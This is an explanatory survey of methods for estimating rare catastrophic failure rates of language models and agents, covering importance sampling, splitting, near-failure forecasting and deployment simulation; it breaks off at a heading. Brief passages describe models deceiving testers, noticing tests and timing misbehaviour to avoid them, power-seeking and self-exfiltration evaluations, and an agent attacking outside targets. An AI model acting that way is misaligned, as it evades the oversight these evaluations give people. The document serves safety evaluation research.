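The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of the roughly 100 in which the agent finds the password. Restarting ten copies from each saved state gives about 1,000 new runs, of which about 100 reach the next stage, and the tester repeats this for four stages in total. If the copies behave independently, the 4,000 full or partial runs give an estimate of a rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. With eight such stages, the tester could estimate a rate of 1 in 100 million from 8,000 runs.

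However, copies of the same run share a history. If the backup is missing in only three of the saved states, everything the tester learns about the last stage comes from those three. The stages can also leave out a route to failure. An agent that wipes the database by running a badly configured test suite never looks up the password, so the estimate excludes that kind of failure.

Testers often score each run by how close it is to failing, instead of defining stages by hand, and repeatedly keep the highest-scoring runs. This works only if the score rises before the failure, so it doesn't help with an agent that behaves normally until it meets a trigger and then fails at once.

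### The founding study

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was the first systematic comparison of these methods for language models. Wu and Hilton chose a problem simple enough to check. According to ARC's summary, a small model reads a random text and returns its most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often it returns one particular target token. The model always gives the same response to the same text, so all the randomness comes from the input.

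Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, including strings of hexadecimal digits and jumbled English words. For each kind, they picked 256 targets with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with a very large number of plain samples. Each estimation method could use only about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model. For the rarest targets, only about one in 15,000 plain tests of that size would produce the target at all.

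Two of the methods used importance sampling on the input text:

- **Position by position.** This method makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise the target's score there. It misses combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only if the last two tokens match.
- **Random walk.** This method changes one token of the text at a time and favours texts that give the target a high score, so it can find such combinations.

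Two others extrapolated from activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text:

- **Bell curve.** This method records how far the target's score falls short of the winning score, fits a bell curve to the gaps and calculates how often the gap would close.
- **Recombination.** This method, formally Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each sample's final activations into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. In this way, 65,000 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share in which the target wins.

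Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than both forms of extrapolation. Recombination was the better form of extrapolation, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Of the two sampling methods, the position-by-position method was more accurate on the smaller models and the random walk was more accurate on the larger ones. ARC thinks this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

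The results are less informative about how large the errors would be in practice. Many estimates were zero, which makes the study's error measure infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

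The event was also much simpler than anything an agent does. ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about a single token could block it, and that the behaviours people really worry about involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. The random texts were unrealistic too, because each token was independent of the others.

### Harmful answers from chat models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) moved closer to real use by studying complete answers to harmful requests. They gave five safety-trained chat models 313 such requests, without any tricks to get around the training, and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

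| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model produced the single answer by always choosing its most likely token, and the 10,000 answers by random sampling. A test with one answer per request would therefore miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully.

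Angell and colleagues used activation steering to estimate how often a model answers each request harmfully with fewer samples. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it wrote. This made harmful answers more common, but strong steering also made them less like the original model's harmful answers.

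They used two techniques to limit this mismatch. One blends the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. The other switches back to the original model after the first few tokens, so every later ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. They set the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The reduction is far smaller than the factor of 1,100 in the idealised example with equal weights.

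The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates, because the plain samples used for comparison are imprecise there. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the comparison figure is at least ten times too high. For rates much lower than 1 in 10,000, the study can't show whether the estimates are right.

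They also tested two models on harmless but leading questions, 20 meant to elicit sycophancy and 20 meant to elicit made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated rates. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the per-task rate. Angell and colleagues then extrapolate from the riskiest requests to predict the risk of unseen ones.

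### Thirty times fewer runs

Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger reduction in rollouts in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They used two versions of Qwen 3 4B, the original and one with its tendency to refuse removed. They blended the two models' token scores in different proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share increased, so they extended the line to a share of 100% to estimate the original model's rate.

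For example, if compliance is 10% when the original model's share is 60% and 1% when it is 70%, extending the line gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model. If the rate stops falling at a share of 90%, the true figure is 1 in 10,000, ten times higher. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold in other settings.

The claim of 30 times fewer runs concerns how well the method ranks requests, not the accuracy of its estimated rates. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well their method separated those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never did. A method that overestimated every rate tenfold would get the same score. The ranking would help a developer decide which requests to test further, but it isn't evidence that a rate is below 1 in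 10,000.

### Training a model to fail naturally

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is the study most directly aimed at agents. It is motivated by the risk that an agent given an ordinary prompt will occasionally, by chance, take a disastrous course of action. The method retrains the model's parameters to produce the altered version, instead of steering the activations.

Almost no early run contains the failure, so there is nothing to learn from at first. The method therefore trains on a substitute signal, S, that rises as the failure becomes more likely. It subtracts a penalty, R, for every token at which the altered model's probabilities depart from the original's:

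training objective = S − λ · R

If λ is too small, the altered model soon produces the failure in only a few ways and misses the rest, while too large a λ keeps the model so close to the original that it rarely fails. The method adjusts λ during training, raising it when the weights become too uneven. Unlike activation steering, the method needs no examples of the failure.

In the paper's example, an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive deletion command. The substitute signal could reward deletion commands alone. It would then also reward attempts that fail for lack of permission, but this only wastes samples, because those runs count as zero in the final estimate. A signal that ignored one way of deleting data would be worse, because the altered model might then almost never delete data that way, which would make the estimate too low.

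The experiments used much simpler events. In most cases, the event was a model using a particular token somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. Smaller sets of events required several tokens together or text that a simple classifier would rate as profane. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. More than 300 events had rates as low as one in a billion.

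Such simple events are useful because their true rates are known. Researchers can add up the probability that the model gave a word at each position before its first use, so every text contributes to the measurement even if the word never occurs. For the rarest words, this gave reference rates with errors of 0.74% for GPT-2 and 1.32% for Gemma-2. Plain sampling, which only counts the times a word appears, would need about 100 billion runs to measure a rate of one in a billion to within 10%.

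For words with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting training compute. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

An estimate that is wrong by a factor as large as 16 could still be accurate enough to compare an agent with a limit. If the estimate were one in a million, a true rate 16 times higher would be about 1 in 63,000, still well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. It is less clear whether errors would stay that small for events that a model can reach in many more ways. The paper warns that the observed weights can look uniform when the samples miss an entire group of failures.

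### Sampling without an altered model

Other methods search for rare outputs or inputs without building a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows techniques that physicists use to simulate molecules. A program cuts a completed text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that favours rare texts, and reweights the results to correct for this bias. The paper demonstrates the method by studying how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read.

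Making small changes to a text may not lead from one kind of failure to a very different one. In the tests for *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, this technique found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. But Dorman and colleagues designed it for gradual scores such as readability, where it can move step by step towards the extreme.

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's activations or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's answers. RareTrap uses a separate open model to turn random numbers into prompts, then uses multilevel splitting to move towards prompts that produce increasingly bad behaviour. As few as 200 queries could be enough. The researchers tested 10 open models for overlong and repetitive answers,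 and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for overlong answers only.

The prompts come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, and the rates change with the choice of helper model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Length is also an obvious score for splitting when the behaviour is an overlong answer, but it is harder to score how close an agent is to making an irreversible payment.

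### Estimating a failure without finding one

All of these methods except recombination and the bell curve have to find a failure, or something close to one, before they can estimate its rate. Sometimes this is impossible. ARC gives the example of a model that scrambles its input with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs. A tester would face a similar problem with an agent that has a cryptographic trigger.

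The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate such rates from the structure of the model. Suppose a detector flags an action only if 20 separate internal features are active at once, and each is active in 1 of 100 cases. If the features are independent, the probability of a flagged action is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

No realistic test would find such an action, but the calculation needs only the 20 individual frequencies and an assumption about how the features combine.

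In a real network, nobody knows in advance which features matter. The Center's method follows the distribution of activations through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve in many dimensions with given averages and correlations. It approximates how the first layer changes this distribution, then repeats the calculation for each later layer, using the previous layer's result as the input. If the catastrophe detector is also a neural network, the tester can attach it as the final layers, and the last distribution gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

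This depends on three strong assumptions. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and the Center says it doesn't yet know how to build such a detector. The input distribution must give at least a tiny probability to the situations that would cause a catastrophe. And the simplified distributions must stay accurate in the extreme cases that matter, even though the methods for fitting them mostly optimize for accuracy in ordinary cases.

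Assuming that the features are independent is particularly risky. If they tend to be active together, multiplying their frequencies can badly underestimate the danger, as it can with an agent and its monitor. For example, an agent might become both more hurried and more willing to skip confirmation when its task is about to time out.

The Center argues that even a rough estimate could reveal a deceptive system. Such a system would sometimes cause a catastrophe deliberately, so its rate should be much higher than that of a harmless system, which would hardly ever take a catastrophic action by accident. A difference that large would be visible even if neither estimate were accurate.

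When the Center published the proposal, it had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments. Wu and Hilton's recombination method, an early version of the idea, also performed worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu have since improved on recombination in some settings by applying multilevel splitting to a model's final activations. They fit a probability distribution to observed activations, draw simulated ones from it, and repeatedly keep those that come closest to producing the target token.

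They tested their method on the same kind of one-token problem, again with models of one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat recombination on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. If underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which a developer worried about catastrophes may prefer. Their method also depends on the fitted distribution being right in regions where no real activation has been seen.

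### What is missing for long tasks

The events in the main studies are far from an agent's work:

| Study | Models | Event | Rarest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 to 4 layers | One token, on random text | One in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models | A harmful answer | About 1 in 10,000 |
| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Words or profanity in a short text | One in a billion |
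| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Compliance with a harmful request | 1 in 100,000, for ranking only |

Long runs are a serious problem for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every token. If the ratios vary independently by about 10% from token to token, V grows exponentially with the number of tokens T, and is about e^(0.01·T) − 1. The table shows how many runs are needed for a relative error of about 10% if the altered agent fails in 10% of runs.

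| Tokens in the run | V | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | about 2,900 |
| 500 | 147 | about 165,000 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | about 24 million |

At 1,000 tokens, using the altered agent takes over 20 times as many runs as plain sampling. A task with 1,000 actions of 200 tokens each would be 200,000 tokens long.

Developers could reduce the problem by altering the agent only at a few critical decisions, much as Angell and colleagues switch back to the original model after the opening tokens. But developers would have to know which decisions lead to catastrophe. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations with a simulated user but haven't tested it.

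Multilevel splitting can avoid these weights by using the original agent, but it needs to restart runs from the middle. A tester can do this on a virtual computer by copying the whole machine, including its files and running programs. A live website is harder to restore, and the tester can't make a person forget an email they have already answered. The tester can simulate the website and the person instead, but the estimate then applies to the simulated world.

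Importance sampling doesn't need such restarts, but it requires deliberately making an agent dangerous. An agent that fails in a tenth of its runs has to stay in a sandbox, so the estimate again depends on how closely the sandbox resembles the real environment.

The catastrophic action also needs a definition that a program can apply to every run. This is easy if the definition depends only on whether an answer contains a particular word or on how long the answer is. For vaguer events, ARC suggests asking another model a fixed question, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. The estimate is then the rate at which that model answers yes, so missed failures and false alarms distort it as they do in plain sampling.

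A per-task rate also averages over tasks, but most methods for complete answers start from one fixed prompt. These methods can estimate how often an agent deletes a database by chance during a given job, but not how often its jobs contain a rare trigger. To estimate the per-task rate, the tester would have to vary both the tasks and the agent's choices, and account for the failures that either search misses.

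### An estimate is not a guaranteed bound

The upper bound from a plain test holds however the agent fails, as long as the test's assumptions about tasks and detector are met. An importance sampling estimate also relies on the altered agent reaching every important kind of failure. The estimate's calculated error covers chance variation among the failures found, but not the failures the altered agent never reaches.

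A tester could try to get both advantages by taking half of the runs from the original agent and half from the altered one. No weight can then be greater than 2, so a few enormous weights can't distort the result. But if none of the runs fails, the upper bound is about 6/n instead of 3/n. Getting the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 runs without a failure, of which 30,000 come from the original agent. The plain test needs the same 30,000 runs from the original agent, so the altered runs add nothing to the guarantee.

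Altered runs are more useful as evidence that an agent is unsafe. The original agent could also produce any failure seen in these runs, with a probability that the tester can calculate. Nazeri and colleagues use this to obtain a "sound" lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Their program explores possible answers token by token, starting with those that look both likely and harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, because exploring more answers can only increase the total.

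The program gives a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, so it can show that a model exceeds a limit but never that it meets one. In one test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the program could generate up to 1,000 tokens and proved that this chance was at least about 1 in 2.4 million. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens could show only that the chance was probably below 5.2%. These bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and they can't show whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, which lies between them.

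To prove an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 in the same way, the program would have to find harmless answers that together make up 99.99% of the probability. That may be possible if the model answers only yes or no. An agent that writes thousands of tokens has so many possible runs, each with a tiny probability, that no program could examine enough of them.

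## Can the rate at deployment scale be forecast from near-failures?

A tester who has measured the risk of 1,000 prompts doesn't know the risk of the worst prompt among the millions that users will send. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting that risk. The tester finds the prompts that came closest to producing a failure, measures how steeply the risk rises among them, and assumes that the trend continues as the number of prompts grows.

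### From near-failures to a forecast

The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 10,000 answers and one that fails once in a billion both look safe if the tester samples a single answer, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is much closer to failure.

The tester converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

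ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1 in 100 million has a score of −2.9, 1 in 10,000 has −2.2, and 1 in 10 has −0.8. Scores have no upper limit, but every score converts back to a probability below 1, so the forecast is always a valid probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Anthropic assumes that among the riskiest queries

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the risk among n queries, the tester looks for the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

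ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints a minus sign before b in this last step, which appears to be a misprint.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has 1 in 100 million, with the other eight on the line between them. Then a is about −3.32 and b about −14.28. Written as powers of ten, the two probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, so the exponent halves when queries become ten times rarer. Extending the line continues the halving:

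| Number of queries | Forecast risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

If each of the 1,000 test queries were answered once, there would almost certainly be no failures. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one query for which about a tenth of the answers are failures.

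The forecast is not an upper bound. Each query has a 1 in n chance of exceeding the forecast score, so the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is about 63%.

### Why a straight line?

Averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what the quantities are. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many quantities similarly approaches one of only three shapes. One has a fixed upper limit, another produces occasional values far beyond all the others, and the Gumbel distribution lies between them.

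For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above ψ is

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)), or about e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) when ψ is large

The logarithm of the approximation is −(ψ − μ)/β, a straight line in ψ, so each equal increase in the score ψ cuts the number of queries scoring above it by the same factor.

Anthropic expects a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training. A model's prediction error falls regularly with more training, and picking the riskiest query from a larger set resembles a longer optimisation, so the highest risk found might rise just as regularly. This analogy is not a proof, and the case for the method rests mainly on whether its forecasts come true.

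A Gumbel distribution for the largest score doesn't guarantee that log S is a straight line at the scale of a real test either. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the bell curve as a counterexample. Its largest values approach a Gumbel distribution, but its log S keeps bending downwards. A line through the values that 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 draws exceed would put the 1-in-100,000 value at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true figure is 4.3. This forecast is too high, which errs on the side of caution, but it would be too low if the tail bent the other way.

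### How accurate were the forecasts?

Anthropic first tested whether its models would reveal information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract the information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

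Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers.

A second group of experiments tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself or important information to an outside location). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In one question, which Anthropic uses as an example of power-seeking, the model had to choose whether it would rather create new policies for a government agency or analyse the existing ones. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

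The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. Anthropic reports the average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them into factors.

| Forecast | Anthropic's method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query, for a harmful sentence | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, for a harmful keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
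| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 19 times | 330 times |
| Risk of the worst system prompt, for a misaligned choice | 1.14 times | 1.32 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The method beats the baseline, but a 47-fold error is large for a safety decision. If the forecast were 1 in 10,000, an error of that size would put the true figure at either 1 in 470,000 or 1 in 213. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The harmful-sentence forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

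The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because each question has only two options. The worst system prompt often makes the misaligned option very likely, which leaves little room for error. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than not, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Anthropic cautions that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations.

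The researchers also sampled 100 or 500 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, which is closer to what a tester of agents would have to do. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest risk seen in the test. When the highest risk rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted the change 75% of the time.

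None of these checks went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The test queries and the larger sets also came from the same source, so the experiments measured only the effect of scale.

### The worst task and the average task

The risk on the worst task can be much higher than the average rate per task. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, the worst of a million tasks has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure when the risk is spread evenly, but is practically certain to fail when the risk is concentrated in a few tasks that trigger the failure.

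Anthropic's forecast of the chance of at least one failure is more closely related to the rate. If the model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

When n queries are drawn independently at random from the stated set, the probability of at least one failure, averaged over all possible draws, is 1 − (1 − rate)^n. A tester can therefore calculate this probability from the failure rate per query, or the rate from the probability.

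The tester can also estimate the per-task rate by averaging the elicitation probabilities along the fitted line. In the worked example, the average is about 1 in 175,000, although the worst of 100,000 queries produces a failure in a tenth of its answers. With one answer to each of those queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 44%.

This average depends almost entirely on the extrapolation. About 99% of it comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, which a test of 1,000 queries can hardly sample. About a third comes from queries rarer than 1 in 100,000.

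### Why forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum break the error of a forecast into parts, counting an error as positive if the forecast is too high:

error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is the error that remains even if the true tail is perfectly straight. The ten highest scores in a random sample never lie exactly on the line. This scatter makes the least-squares fit show the share of queries falling too slowly as the score rises, so the extended line usually forecasts too much risk. With 44 test prompts and a larger set of 891, the average forecast matches the worst score among about 2,400 prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias, but a cautious developer might prefer to leave it in.

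The curvature term is the error that arises when the tail bends away from the line. If very risky queries become scarce faster than the line predicts, as with the bell curve, this error adds to the rank term and raises the forecast further. If they become scarce more slowly, the two errors partly cancel.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one. It appears when a rare group of high-risk tasks is missing from the test but present in deployment. If the group makes up a share ε of all tasks, the chance of this happening with m test tasks and N deployment tasks is

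(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a group of tasks makes up 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of a million tasks would include about 100. When the test misses the group, the fitted line describes only the ordinary tasks, and the forecast can be far too low.

We therefore can't rely on the usual bias towards over-prediction as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum also made forecasts on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and these were too low for all eleven models they tested. The shape of the tail on WildChat varied greatly with the kind of score they used and the size of the test.

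### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecasts work better. At each training step, a program randomly divides a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set. It forecasts the highest scores in the deployment set from the test set, compares them with the actual scores, and adjusts the model to reduce the "forecastability loss":

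loss = Σ wⱼ · (forecast for the j-th riskiest task − its actual score)²

The weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. The program draws a new division of the tasks at every step, because when the division was fixed, the model learned to match those particular tasks.

Because the forecasts tend to be too high, training can easily make them accurate by making the model more dangerous. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum block the part of each update that would raise a task's risk. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

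In their first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, received a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts in the pool were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a few contained attack text optimised by a program. After training, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt was about 60 times smaller on passwords the model had never seen. Training directly against leaks and applying a simple correction to the forecasts each reduced the error by a factor of less than 20. The worst prompt's leak probability also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

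The other experiment used a program that navigates an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were dense with traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three. The risk score was the reward the program was expected to lose compared with the best possible route. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as direct training against lost reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. With a simple correction added to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecastability training and 26 for direct training.

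A follow-up suggests that much of the gain in the password game may come from how training changed the spread of the leak probabilities, rather than from a straighter tail. Training lowered the probabilities and squeezed their logarithms together, which shrinks any forecast's error. On a harder set of passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of 185, but after correcting for the squeezing, it was about five times larger than before training. The correction is only a rough diagnostic, but a version of the method that limits both the squeezing and changes to the model achieved much smaller gains, 4.4-fold on passwords and 3.2-fold on WildChat prompts. Those gains mostly remained after the correction.

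The training also needs examples of the rare failure. The test passwords were new, but the model had already trained on the same kinds of attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would make an unknown kind of failure predictable.

### Could this work for agents?

An agent can reach the same catastrophic action through many different runs, so a tester can't compute the action's elicitation probability from the model as easily as the probability of one fixed sentence. The straightforward alternative is to repeat each task and count the failures. At $300 per run, running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would cost $30 million, more than three times as much as the plain test of 29,956 runs.

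Even then, there may be no line to fit. Suppose every task carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. The 100,000 runs will contain about ten failures, most likely on ten different tasks. Each of those tasks will seem to fail 1% of the time, a hundred times its true risk. Their scores will be identical, and the remaining tasks will have an estimated probability of zero, which has no finite score. Dividing the ten failures by the 100,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400.

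The method is more promising if risk varies strongly between tasks. Anthropic suggests that testers could stop sampling queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, or use importance sampling. A tester might run an agent ten times on every task, then use most of the test budget on the tasks with failures or near-failures. The final estimates should come from fresh runs, because on some of the selected tasks the agent will have done unusually badly in the first ten runs by chance.

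A graded score could also reduce the number of runs needed. For an agent that pays invoices, the tester could record the size of each mistaken payment and extrapolate from small losses to ruinous ones. This assumes large losses have the same causes as small ones. Misreading an invoice might explain many small errors but not a transfer of the firm's entire balance to a fraudster. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that financial losses may have heavier tails than the scores they studied, in which case a straight-line extrapolation could underestimate the worst loss.

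They could calculate the expected loss on each grid exactly, which nobody can do for an agent working with real software. In one experiment they trained on scores estimated from sampled attempts, but still used exact scores to evaluate the forecasts. It is still unknown how well the method would work with a few noisy runs of each long task.

Running each task more times can't reveal a kind of failure that none of the tested tasks can cause. Suppose the worked example describes an agent's ordinary tasks, but 1 task in 10,000 also contains a trigger that always makes the agent delete a database. If none of the tested tasks contains the trigger, the tester will forecast a 10% risk for the worst of 100,000 tasks, even though about ten of them will fail every time. The per-task failure rate implied by the line will be about 18 times too low.

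A low forecast therefore can't replace the upper bound from a plain test. The forecast has no stated confidence level, and Anthropic lists uncertainty estimates among future improvements. A high forecast is easier to act on, because the developer can investigate the riskiest test tasks before release. Anthropic also suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to detect when a model is getting closer to the unwanted behaviour.

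## Does a rate measured in tests hold in deployment?

A test result can be correct and still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the agent. Users may give the agent tasks that the test left out, or run it in a different environment. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A model with hidden aims could also time its misbehaviour so that a test is unlikely to catch it.

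### Different tasks and surroundings

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the test and those in use. In the simplest case, the tasks and their risks are the same, but some tasks come up more often in use than in the test. If no task is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. With k = 5, a bound of 1 in 10,000 from the test becomes 1 in 2,000 in use. To get a bound of 1 in 10,000 in use, the tester would need about 150,000 clean runs instead of 29,956.

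A failure rate measured in tests is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of tasks the tests left out. If 1% of tasks in deployment are of a new kind, and the agent fails on 1 in 100 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000.

The rate can also depend on how a task is set up. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI summarises AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, in which the agent could apparently reach the internet. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra acted maliciously towards outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, a rate 30 times lower. AISI published a higher figure, 29.2%, later that month, so details of the set-up or scoring other than this wording probably matter too.

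The same safeguard can also have different effects on different models. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, an instruction to ask the user before certain actions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can reduce the mismatch by taking their test from records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way of doing this that OpenAI published in June 2026. Deployment Simulation has five steps:

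1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Fix a list of behaviours, with a grading instruction for each, and count how often each one occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
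5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

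Checking a forecast after release is convincing only if the forecasters can't adjust it to fit the results. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, having made their simulation more realistic, they replaced those forecasts, but no one on the team had yet seen the real rates. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and both corrections made their own method look worse.

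### How accurate were the forecasts?

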